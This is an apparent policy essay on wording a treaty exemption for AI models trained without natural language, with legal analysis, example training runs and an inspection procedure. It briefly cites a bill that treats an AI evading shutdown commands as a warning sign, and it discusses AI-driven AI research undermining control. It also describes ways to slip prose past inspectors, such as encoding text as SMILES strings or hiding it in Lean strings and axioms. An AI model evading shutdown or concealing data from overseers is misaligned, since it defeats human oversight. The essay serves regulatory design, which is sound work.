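In copyright law, "literary" means little more than "written in symbols". The US Copyright Act defines literary works broadly enough to include works expressed in numbers, and Article 10 of the TRIPS Agreement says that computer programs, in source or object code, shall be "protected as literary works". A lawyer could cite Article 10 to argue that Python should be classed with novels, but the same argument would apply to object code, and hardly anyone would call a string of ones and zeros a human language. The phrase "protected as" also suggests that the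 negotiators were extending the category to something that didn't obviously belong in it.

Article 10(2) protects a database if someone used enough creativity in selecting or arranging its contents, but it doesn't protect the data themselves. A carefully chosen collection of protein sequences might qualify while every sequence in it remained free to copy. A single SMILES string probably gets no protection either, because the molecule and the rules of the notation leave the writer almost no choice.

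If a treaty exempted models that had never trained on literary works in the copyright sense, the exemption would rule out training on Python and most Lean files but allow training on bare SMILES and FASTA data. This would partly address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about traces of people, because copyright depends on a person's creative choices. But it would fail for generated code. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter in 2025, so Python written entirely by a chatbot would probably not qualify as a protected work, even though the chatbot learned to write it from human text.

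### Code as speech

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software, and treated posting a program online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued when the government told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She found "no meaningful difference" between high-level programming languages and German or French.

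This quotation is the best one for arguing that code is natural language, but Patel also compared code to music and mathematical equations, which are not natural languages. She only had to decide whether code communicates ideas, and many things besides human language do that. An appeals court agreed with her in 1999, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the appeal never produced a binding precedent.

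Peter Junger, the law professor who brought Junger v. Daley, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials said he could export a printed book chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version that included most of the same programs. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They also accepted that the government might have good reasons to regulate what the code could do, and sent the case back to the lower court.

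A court can protect code as speech and still restrict it, as the Second Circuit did in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). Eric Corley's magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law behind the order targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs and not any idea it expressed.

The Corley court also said that a novel written in object code, with ones and zeros for every letter, would have the same constitutional protection as if it were written in English. An inspector should treat a novel encoded in DNA letters the same way, because changing the alphabet doesn't change what the symbols express.

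None of these three courts had to define natural language, and all would probably have reached the same result if told that Python isn't a natural language. Their distinction between what code expresses and what it does is more useful than a definition would be. A treaty could similarly classify code by what training on it does to a model, without settling what kind of language it is.

The cases may also matter for any US statute that enacts the exemption. A law that permitted training on protein sequences but forbade the same training on novels would distinguish data partly by content, and US courts are suspicious of laws that treat speech differently based on its content. It is far from clear that a training run counts as speech. Still, the law would be easier to defend if Congress justified the distinction by the abilities a model acquires, as the law in Corley was justified by what the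 program could do.

### A lower threshold for biological data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer than any of these cases to a test based on training data. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

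The lower figure would have covered models the size of ESM3 and the larger Evo 2, but not quite the smaller Evo 2. The order's threshold was a thousand times lower for the kind of data that an exemption for narrow AI would favour, because its drafters were worried about biological weapons rather than general intelligence.

The order did not define "primarily", which could mean more than half of the data or just the largest share. A dataset with 40% DNA, 30% English and 30% Python meets only the second definition.

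The share also depends on the unit. Suppose a developer combines 60 billion letters of DNA with 160 billion characters of English. DNA models typically use one token per letter, while a token of English covers about four characters, so the dataset contains 60 billion tokens of DNA and 40 billion of English. It is 60% DNA by tokens but 27% by characters. If the developer trains the model on the English three times and the DNA once, DNA makes up a third of the tokens processed.

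Earlier training is another gap. NatureLM's developers mostly used notation, but they started from language models already trained on much more text, so over its whole history NatureLM was trained primarily on human language. Even in the later stage, some of the notation described materials and small molecules, which aren't obviously "biological sequence data".

Under the order, a company that wanted to avoid reporting had an incentive to add other data. A developer had to report a DNA run of 2×10²³ FLOP, but mixing in slightly more web text than DNA would bring the run to a little over 4×10²³ FLOP and make it subject to the general limit, which was much higher, so no report would be needed. The resulting model would also be more general. An exemption would reverse the incentive, since the developer would want enough DNA to qualify, plus as much English as the word "primarily" allowed. With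 a threshold of one half, English could make up nearly half of a very large dataset.

### Code counts as text in the European guidelines

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to do a wide range of tasks well. That definition is hard to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language, as text or audio, or images or video from text.

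In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission states that it understands "text" to include "code". A model trained only on Python would therefore meet the indicator if its training used enough computation. The Commission singles out language because it lets a model "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and says that no other kind of output confers such a wide range of capabilities. It doesn't explain why code belongs with language, though the experiments on code and reasoning suggest a fair justification.

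The footnote concerns what a model generates, while the guidelines use "natural language" elsewhere for training data, so the footnote doesn't make code a natural language. A determined lawyer could still argue otherwise, because one example describes a model trained on "natural language data (i.e. text)". If text includes code, then code might seem to be natural language data. The parenthesis more likely just means that the data are written, but a treaty that copied both phrases would have the same ambiguity.

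The indicator can also be wrong in either direction. A model that meets it isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a versatile model can still be general-purpose without meeting it. The guidelines illustrate this with models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Those in the table are all out of scope, provided they can do only the tasks described. The last column is an estimate of how they would be classified under a different rule that allowed no human language in the training data.

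| Model in the guidelines | Meets the indicator? | Would it pass a strict data test? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, it learns from speech and transcripts |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Writes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes | Probably, if the images have no captions |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Yes for chess, but some games are full of dialogue |
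| Models weather or physical systems | No | Yes |

(The image tools are an odd case. The indicator mentions only models that turn text into images, yet the guidelines treat a model that sharpens existing images as meeting it.)

A transcription system is trained on thousands of hours of recordings in which people argue, bargain and make plans, but it may only be able to transcribe speech. The Commission would exclude it because of its narrow abilities, whereas a strict data test would treat it like a chatbot despite those limits.

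None of the examples involves DNA, proteins or molecules. Evo 2's output is text in that it consists of letters, but the model can't use them to hold a conversation or explain anything, so the reason for singling out language hardly applies. Of the examples, the weather model is the most similar. AlphaProof is harder to classify because its Lean proofs are also code. It would probably meet the indicator but still be exempt because it only proves theorems.

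For models that predict the next token, a rule about output has nearly the same effect as a rule about training data, since a model trained only on DNA can generate only DNA. The effects differ when a model's output is a different kind of data from what it was trained on. For example, a company could train a model on the whole internet to score how persuasive a message is. Because the model returns only a number, it wouldn't meet the European indicator, although it would have learned much about what convinces people. Regulators could still class it as general-purpose if it proved versatile, but a treaty that copied only the indicator would not cover it.

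The European Commission's consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission explains that the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. The final guidelines don't bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

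### Definitions that ignore data

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary they issued three weeks earlier, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

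The wording changed before the bill reached Congress. The sponsors' later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first version would cover a system that only equalled people in many fields, but the second would not. Neither the summary nor the release mentions training data or an exemption for narrow systems.

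The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) says the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced".

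With the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the narrow scientific models built so far wouldn't need an exemption from the pause. The larger Evo 2 model used less than a quarter of that. But a successor that used five times as many operations would be subject to the pause on the same terms as a chatbot, and so would a model that used as many as Evo 2 if the secretary lowered the threshold to 10²⁴.

The bill would also prohibit systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown commands, improving the design of biological weapons and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. A code-only model that learned to do AI research would pass a data test that allowed code, but this rule would prohibit it. The rule would also prohibit a DNA model that could design a dangerous virus, even if the data test allowed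 DNA sequences.

Under a capability ban, a laboratory might discover only at the end of a training run that it had built something illegal, so Scher and colleagues count computation instead. The bill partly deals with this problem by combining a capability ban with a compute limit. An exemption could similarly use a data test as a first filter before anyone tests the finished model.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, follows the same pattern. According to CongressDocket, an unofficial guide to legislation, the bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for advanced systems and defines superintelligence by capability. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it. This gives officials less freedom than the Sanders and Casar bill, but updating the definition would take longer when the technology changes.

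Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, were still in committee in November 2026. When the sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, as HK01 reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause to be a priority from the first day. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

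### If the treaty doesn't define "natural language"

Negotiators sometimes leave a term undefined because they can't agree on what it should mean. If a treaty exempted "models not trained on natural language" without defining the phrase, and a laboratory applied to train a model on five trillion tokens of Python and Java, someone would have to decide whether the model qualified.

International lawyers would start with Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in their context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and its annexes. The reader must also consider what the parties later agree or do, and any other relevant international law that applies between them. If the parties intended a term to have a special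 meaning, that meaning applies. China has joined the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

The laboratory would have a good argument from ordinary meaning. People say "natural language" largely to distinguish English and Mandarin from programming languages, and the standards bodies define it the same way. If the term also covered code, the word "natural" would add almost nothing, and the drafters could have just written "language". Context might also support the laboratory. If another article mentioned "source code", as the reporting rules in a treaty like this probably would, the laboratory could argue that the drafters named code when they meant to include it.

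An opposing government would begin with the treaty's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence. Training on code can improve a model's reasoning, and a model that writes excellent code might automate AI research. The government could argue that negotiators who wanted to keep general systems out of the exemption can't have meant to let such models in. It might also cite TRIPS as a relevant rule, since it binds both the United States and China and treats programs like other writing. This argument would be weak, because TRIPS governs how programs are protected, not what kind of language they are.

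A court can use a law's purpose to choose between meanings that its words allow, but not to replace those words. The laboratory should therefore win on the question of whether Python is a natural language. The law's purpose is also less one-sided than the government would claim, since an exemption exists to permit some training, and any exemption carries some risk.

But the government has a better argument that doesn't depend on how anyone classifies Python. The clause's test is whether the model trained on natural language, and ordinary code files contain plenty of it. Kocetkov and colleagues found that comments made up 18% of the Python they measured, by volume. If comments made up the same share of the laboratory's tokens, the model would train on 900 billion tokens of comments, mostly English. It would be odd to say that such a model hadn't trained on natural language, so the laboratory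 would probably lose unless it removed the comments before training.

The same reading would deny the exemption to a protein model because of the headers in its FASTA files, but grant it to a model trained on five trillion tokens of stripped code. The laboratory could object that this is absurd. Article 32 lets a reader consult the negotiating records when the usual method gives a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result or leaves the meaning unclear. A court might ignore the headers if the records showed that delegates had discussed protein databases as a typical exempt case, but the records wouldn't help if nobody had raised the matter.

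Translation could also matter, because a treaty between the United States and China would probably have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts, and perhaps a French one if other countries joined. Chinese uses the same word, *yuyan*, for human and programming languages, so the dispute would again depend on the word for "natural". French uses *langage* for programming languages and *langue* for languages such as French and Mandarin, so a French text that said *langue naturelle* would make it even harder to include Python. Under Article 33, a term is presumed to mean the same thing in every authentic text, and any remaining difference is resolved by adopting the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's purpose.

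The meaning of "natural language" might also change over time. In a 2009 dispute between the United States and China over audiovisual products, the WTO's appeals body decided that China's commitment on distributing "sound recordings" covered electronic distribution as well as physical discs. It reasoned that general terms like these can apply to new things as technology develops. "Natural language" is also a general term, so if people came to write most software in something like Inform 7, a later tribunal could decide that much of what programmers then called code was natural language.

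Officials, such as those of the treaty agency in the MIRI draft, would probably interpret the clause long before a court did. Under Article 31, the parties' conduct counts as evidence of a term's meaning if it shows that they agree on it. If the agency approved several code-only runs and no government objected, the laboratory's reading would become much harder to challenge. A government that wanted code to count as natural language would need to object to the first application, even if the model was small and harmless.

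## Ways to word the exemption, tested on example training runs

Applying a clause to particular training runs is an easy way to find its flaws. The five clauses below are illustrations that nobody has proposed as treaty text. Each completes the same sentence, which relies on the carveout power in the draft by Scher and colleagues: "The Coalition Technical Body may authorise a training run above the Strict Threshold if ..."

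| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Language clause | the training data contain no natural language, meaning any language with an ISO 639 code, including controlled versions of it. |
| Authorship clause | the training data contain no symbols that a person wrote, including computer code, or that a model trained on such symbols produced. |
| List clause | all the training data are in notations that Annex A lists, and pass the checker that the annex names for each. |
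| Cap clause | natural language, including words inside other kinds of file, makes up no more than 1% of the training tokens. |
| Staged clause | (a) the training data contain no natural-language sentences, (b) all the model's training together takes at most 5×10²⁴ FLOP, and (c) the model passes the Body's capability tests during and after training. |

Suppose that Annex A lists DNA and protein sequences (with organism names from a published register), SMILES strings, and Lean theorems and proofs.

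In every clause, "training data" means all data ever used to adjust the model's parameters, so further training on molecules can't make an existing chatbot exempt. A drafter could build on the draft's definition of a training run, which already covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play.

The language clause takes its definition from a standard for language codes. ISO's *Code for individual languages and language groups* excludes formal languages, such as programming and markup languages. An older part of the standard (ISO, 2007) includes constructed languages, except those designed only for machines. An Esperanto novel would therefore count as natural language, although Esperanto didn't develop in a community.

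### Five training runs

The runs below differ only in their data. Each trains a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch using 2×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the larger Evo 2. By the usual rule of thumb, that means about 8.3 trillion training tokens. A SMILES run that large would be implausible today, but a treaty has to cover runs that nobody has tried yet.

- The DNA and protein model trains on FASTA files without their headers. Its developer keeps each organism's name as a tag, and the tags make up 0.1% of the tokens.
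- The code model trains on Python and Java. Its developer has deleted the comments and quoted text, and renamed everything that programmers had named to `x1`, `x2` and so on.
- The Lean prover trains on proofs with English explanations, which make up 30% of the tokens.
- The chemistry model trains on SMILES strings, a few of which have English captions, such as "A bitter white solid that relieves pain but can irritate the stomach." The captions make up 0.8% of the tokens.
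- The grid-trained protein model first trains on 80 billion tokens of changing grids, like those of Lee and colleagues, and then on protein sequences with no tags.

We judge each result against the exemption's purpose, which is to let narrow science continue while excluding models that learn how people think and persuade, or that could speed up AI research. The DNA model and the grid-trained protein model should therefore qualify, but the Lean prover should not, because it would train on about 2.5 trillion tokens of English reasoning.

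The chemistry model is harder to judge. A few thousand captions would do no harm, but its captions come to 67 billion tokens, about two and a half times as much text as the text-only models in Ma and colleagues' comparison were trained on. It shouldn't qualify until its developer replaces the sentences in the captions with keywords. Whether the code model should qualify is disputed.

| | DNA and protein model | Code model | Lean prover | Chemistry model | Grid-trained protein model |
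|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible result | Exempt | Disputed | Refused | Refused | Exempt |
| Language clause | Wrongly refused | Exempt | Refused | Refused | Exempt |
| Authorship clause | Wrongly refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Exempt |
| List clause | Exempt | Refused | Refused | Refused | Wrongly refused |
| Cap clause | Exempt | Exempt | Refused | Wrongly exempt | Exempt |
| Staged clause | Exempt if it passes the tests | Depends on the tests | Refused | Refused | Exempt if it passes the tests |

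### Why the clauses give wrong results

The language clause excludes the DNA model because of tags like *Escherichia coli*. Its developer could replace every name with a number and reapply, and the model would learn the same biology. So the exclusion adds a little work for the developer without making anyone safer.

The code model qualifies for the exemption through the same kind of cleaning. Python's keywords, such as `while`, are English words, but they belong to a programming language, which the ISO standard excludes from natural language. Waheed and colleagues found that code's structure mattered more than its comments or names, though only in models that already knew English. A ban on natural language therefore mainly determines how thoroughly a developer has to clean the files, and doesn't really settle what to do about code.

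The DNA model also fails the authorship clause because of its tags. Even if the Lean developer deleted all the English explanations, the clause would still exclude any proof that a mathematician wrote by hand, while allowing an identical proof from a simple generator. How the clause applies to chemistry is unclear, because software writes most SMILES strings, but often from structures that a chemist drew.

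Without its final words, about models trained on human-written symbols, the clause would exempt a model trained on novels written by a chatbot.

The list clause doesn't exempt the grid-trained model because grids aren't in the annex. This result is wrong, but officials can correct it by adding grids, and in the meantime nobody has trained anything dangerous. The draft treaty already uses a similar list for training methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, which names the methods developers may use in runs above 10²² FLOP. The draft counts data curation and data generation as methods, so officials might need to add training on grids first to the Whitelist as well as adding grids to the annex.

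An annex of permitted notations would need an emergency power to quickly remove any that turn out to be dangerous. The draft gives the head of the treaty agency a similar power to change FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency. These changes last thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The power does not cover the Whitelist.

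The cap clause exempts the chemistry model because 67 billion tokens is a small share of a very large dataset. A 1% cap on a dataset this size would allow 83 billion tokens of English, and a developer could choose when to use them. Aryabumi and colleagues got their best results when models trained on code early and text last, so a developer could train on 8.2 trillion tokens of stripped code, finish with 83 billion tokens of conversation, and claim the exemption for what might be a usable chatbot.

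An absolute limit would be better than a percentage, but the DNA model's tags would still exceed it, because they total 8.3 billion tokens, mostly repeated names. A drafter could solve this by counting each distinct piece of text only once. Then 100,000 different tags, each as long as Evo 2's tag for *E. coli*, would count as about 2 million words, while billions of different captions would still exceed the limit.

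The staged clause avoids all these errors, but only because it leaves the hardest question to tests that someone would have to invent. Inspectors would need problems in the model's own notation, such as the bit-string rules that Breslow and colleagues wrote in DNA letters, because an English exam wouldn't work. They could also do a supervised test in which they train a copy of the model on a little English, see how quickly it learns to answer questions, and then delete it.

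The draft treaty would support such tests. Its agency can request checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and pause a run or a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. But the fixed ceiling of 5×10²⁴ FLOP would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a run at the ceiling could produce a model as able as one that takes 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Officials would therefore have to keep lowering the ceiling.

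The exemption for the DNA model is right only if other rules deal with biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a deliberate process for identifying the biological data most likely to enable misuse. It also proposes an initial classification, with legal and technical controls on the riskiest data. The vast majority of biological data would stay easy to obtain. These controls would fit the list clause well, because the annex could permit protein and DNA sequences in general but exclude the restricted ones. Under the staged clause, the tests could include virus design.

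### How an inspector would check compliance

A developer would first declare what the training data are. The EU's AI Act already requires a public summary of the training content for general-purpose models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers a scheme for scoring these summaries separately on relevance, accuracy and consistency with the model's other documentation. The summary includes a field for data from sources outside the main categories. A treaty form would need the same field, because otherwise a developer could leave out data that didn't fit the other categories.

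But an inspector needs the files in a dataset, not just a summary, to measure what share of it is English. The draft treaty already gives her access to them. She could run software over all the files and then read a random sample herself.

Parsers would be the first tool for most notations. A parser certifies that a file has the right form, but it can't certify what the file means. For example, a developer could use carbon for 0 and nitrogen for 1 in the standard computer code for letters. The word "Hi" then becomes a valid SMILES string:

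```
CNCCNCCCCNNCNCCN
```

A comparison with public databases could catch this, as with a novel written in DNA letters, but it would also flag genuinely new molecules.

Parsers also reject some real code. Code written for an old version of Python may fail under a new one, and Kocetkov and colleagues found syntax errors in 0.7% of their files. Tolerating a failure rate like that would be dangerous, because if the failing files held 0.7% of the tokens in one of these runs, they could contain 58 billion tokens of prose. A safer rule is to delete every file that fails. An honest developer would lose very little data.

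Lean's checker is much stricter than an ordinary parser. Lean's reference manual explains that a successful check protects against incomplete proofs, uses of `sorry`, and honest bugs in tactics. Yet the following theorem would also pass:

```lean
theorem letter :
    "Return my deposit or I will sue." =
    "Return my deposit or I will sue." := rfl
```

The claim is that a piece of text equals itself, and `rfl` proves it. So quoted text is as much of a problem in Lean as in Python, and an inspector would have to remove it along with the comments.

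Axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, are another gap. The manual's section on axioms warns that they can make false claims provable, and that Lean can't check whether new ones are consistent. Someone could add an axiom stating that frightened people lie, then derive theorems about how to question them. Every proof would be valid, but the file would contain a small theory of human behaviour. Limiting developers to a short list of standard axioms would prevent this, although definitions can also describe people.

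Inspectors from rival governments might not trust the same checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can verify the whole of mathlib and runs 20–50% slower than the original. If each government used a different checker, a bug in one would be less likely to mislead both governments. An honest developer could still fail the check, for instance by submitting a proof without the library files it depends on.

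To test whether a developer really removed the comments, an inspector can run her own removal tool on the files. If nothing changes, there were no comments for it to find. A crude tool that deletes everything after a `#` sign would miss Python docstrings, which are in quotation marks. It would also damage this line, in which the `#` is part of a colour code:

```python
colour = "#ff0000"
```

A tool that parses the file first avoids both errors, but it won't find English in names. If the tool also deletes quoted text that a program needs, the file is still usable for training, but the inspector can no longer run it as a test.

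Language identification programs estimate which language a text is in. They help with names and quoted text but are unreliable on short strings and miss encoded text. Searching for individual words would cause many false alarms. For example, every letter in LIVER stands for an amino acid, so if all 20 amino acids were equally common, the word would appear by chance about 300,000 times in a trillion letters of protein. An inspector should look for several words in a row, which random sequences rarely contain.

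Inspectors can check procedural data unusually well by running the generator themselves and comparing its output with the developer's files. The generator must also be short, because a program and starting settings that take up ten kilobytes can't hold much more than ten kilobytes of human writing, however many tokens they generate. A generator that comes with a huge table of numbers would deserve suspicion.

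After all this, an inspector would still want to read some of the data. Suppose a share s of the files contains prose that the software missed. If she reads n files at random, the chance that she finds at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the files contain prose, a sample of 3,000 files has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If all the prose were in one file out of 100 million, the chance would be only 0.003%. That file could be enormous, so she should sample by length as well as by file. The opposite error is to find one stray email in a sample of proofs and conclude that the dataset is full of emails.

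The inspector should choose her sample only after the developer has submitted the final dataset. Otherwise, the developer could clean just the files she planned to read. Under the draft treaty, the agency approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training. That set shouldn't include adding a new kind of data.

### Whether to admit code

One argument for excluding code from the exemption is that a program can act as soon as a computer runs it, whereas a protein sequence does nothing until someone makes the protein in a laboratory. A program can send messages, copy files or break into another machine. A model that writes good programs can therefore affect the world directly if someone connects it to a computer, even if it can't write a sentence.

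Companies are also using models that write code to automate AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research. Still, a model trained on public code would have seen plenty of software for training other models, which is the knowledge that treaty drafters might most want to keep out of an exempt system.

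Scher and colleagues explain why this would be especially bad for a treaty that limits computation. An AI that could do much of AI research might find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the restrictions on hardware. At the current pace of a threefold improvement each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need only 10²² after a little over four years. If automation doubled the pace, to a ninefold improvement each year, this would take about two years. Anyone with 16 H100 chips could then train the model in about a week without telling the agency.

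Such an AI would also be hard to control after training. Governments would have to restrict how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

The models doing this work learned from enormous amounts of English as well as code, which weakens this argument. No published experiment shows that a model trained only on stripped code could do AI research. Such a model couldn't read a paper or a request from a colleague, but it wouldn't need to if people set it problems in code, such as making a training program run faster.

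One argument for exempting code is that narrow code models could suggest the next line, find bugs, or translate old COBOL systems. Many existing models can already do these things, and the draft treaty lets people keep using them. It would also allow new code models. One with 7 billion parameters could train on nearly 240 billion tokens without any report, and one with 40 billion parameters could train on about 4 trillion tokens with approval. Refusing the exemption would therefore deprive programmers of only the largest new models.

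Software verification is a stronger reason. Verifying a program means proving that it always does what its specification requires, which is valuable for a pacemaker or a railway signal. Carneiro wrote the Lean4Lean checker in Lean itself, which made it possible to prove parts of it correct. People do this kind of work slowly, and a model that could do it well might make a lot of software safer, but it would need to understand programs as well as proofs.

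A list of permitted languages could partly separate formal proofs from code by including Lean and leaving out Python. Developers could then verify programs written in Lean, or translate programs in other languages into Lean first. The translation might contain mistakes, though, and officials would have to decide whether verified programs count as proofs.

Another argument concerns defence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, for example "to secure infrastructure" (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Pachocki was discussing powerful AI in general, and his argument applies only partly to a narrow code model. A model that finds security flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker.

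Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the largest code models would add to what is already available. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is good enough for programming and verification, exempting larger ones has little benefit and a serious risk. The case for including code in the exemption is stronger if verification keeps improving with scale and a code-only model is poor at AI research, but nobody has trained a code-only model large enough to find out.

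### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested another way to set limits. He wants AI companies to agree on a level of ability that none of them will exceed until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The agreement would specify what researchers had to achieve first, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In the current method, people or software check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

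He proposes basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the cross-entropy that Hindle and colleagues measured in bits. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms instead, as is usual in AI research, a score of L corresponds to e^L equally likely choices.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
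| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that the post doesn't set the first limit or a starting date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test data.

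A perplexity limit would account for improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP limit misses. Pachocki thinks AI could make a series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently has in mathematics. OpenAI attributes its rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and more computation, but reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

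However, perplexity doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, its models became far more capable by learning to reason at length. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also found that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

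The choice of text matters even more for an exemption based on data. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured all these scores on a fixed snapshot of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3's general abilities, because of what they trained on.

A number like 0.7 also means very different things for different texts. In the natural units OpenAI uses for its scores, the simple models that Hindle and colleagues trained scored about 5.5 on English and in some cases below 1.4 on Java. DNA has only four letters, so a model that gave each letter the same probability would score 1.39 without having learned any biology. A model trained only on a repetitive thermostat log could score close to zero, well below any limit for a frontier model.

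If a treaty measured performance only on code, the code model among the five runs might reach the limit, but the DNA model wouldn't come near it. A model trained entirely on novels and sales calls might not either, although it would learn a great deal about how to influence people. If the treaty used newspaper articles instead, the code model would look harmless. A developer who knew which text the inspectors used could also stay under the limit by keeping similar material out of the training data, so that the model scored badly.

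Even on the same text, scores are comparable only if the models divide it into tokens in the same way. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models because they all use the same tokens. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as saying that companies might otherwise have to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

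Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 nats per token, while another divides it into 400 tokens and has an average loss of 0.55. The first model predicts the file better, at 0.29 bits per byte compared with 0.32 for the second. The second has a lower loss per token because its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to guess.

An inspector could use the same measurement to check what a developer has declared. A model trained only on proteins should predict English about as badly as another model with no English in its data. If a checkpoint does much better than that on an article the inspector has just written, the model has probably trained on English that the developer didn't declare. A model with a vocabulary of only 20 amino acids can't take the article as input, so the inspector would need either an encoding for English letters or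 some brief extra training on a copy of the model.
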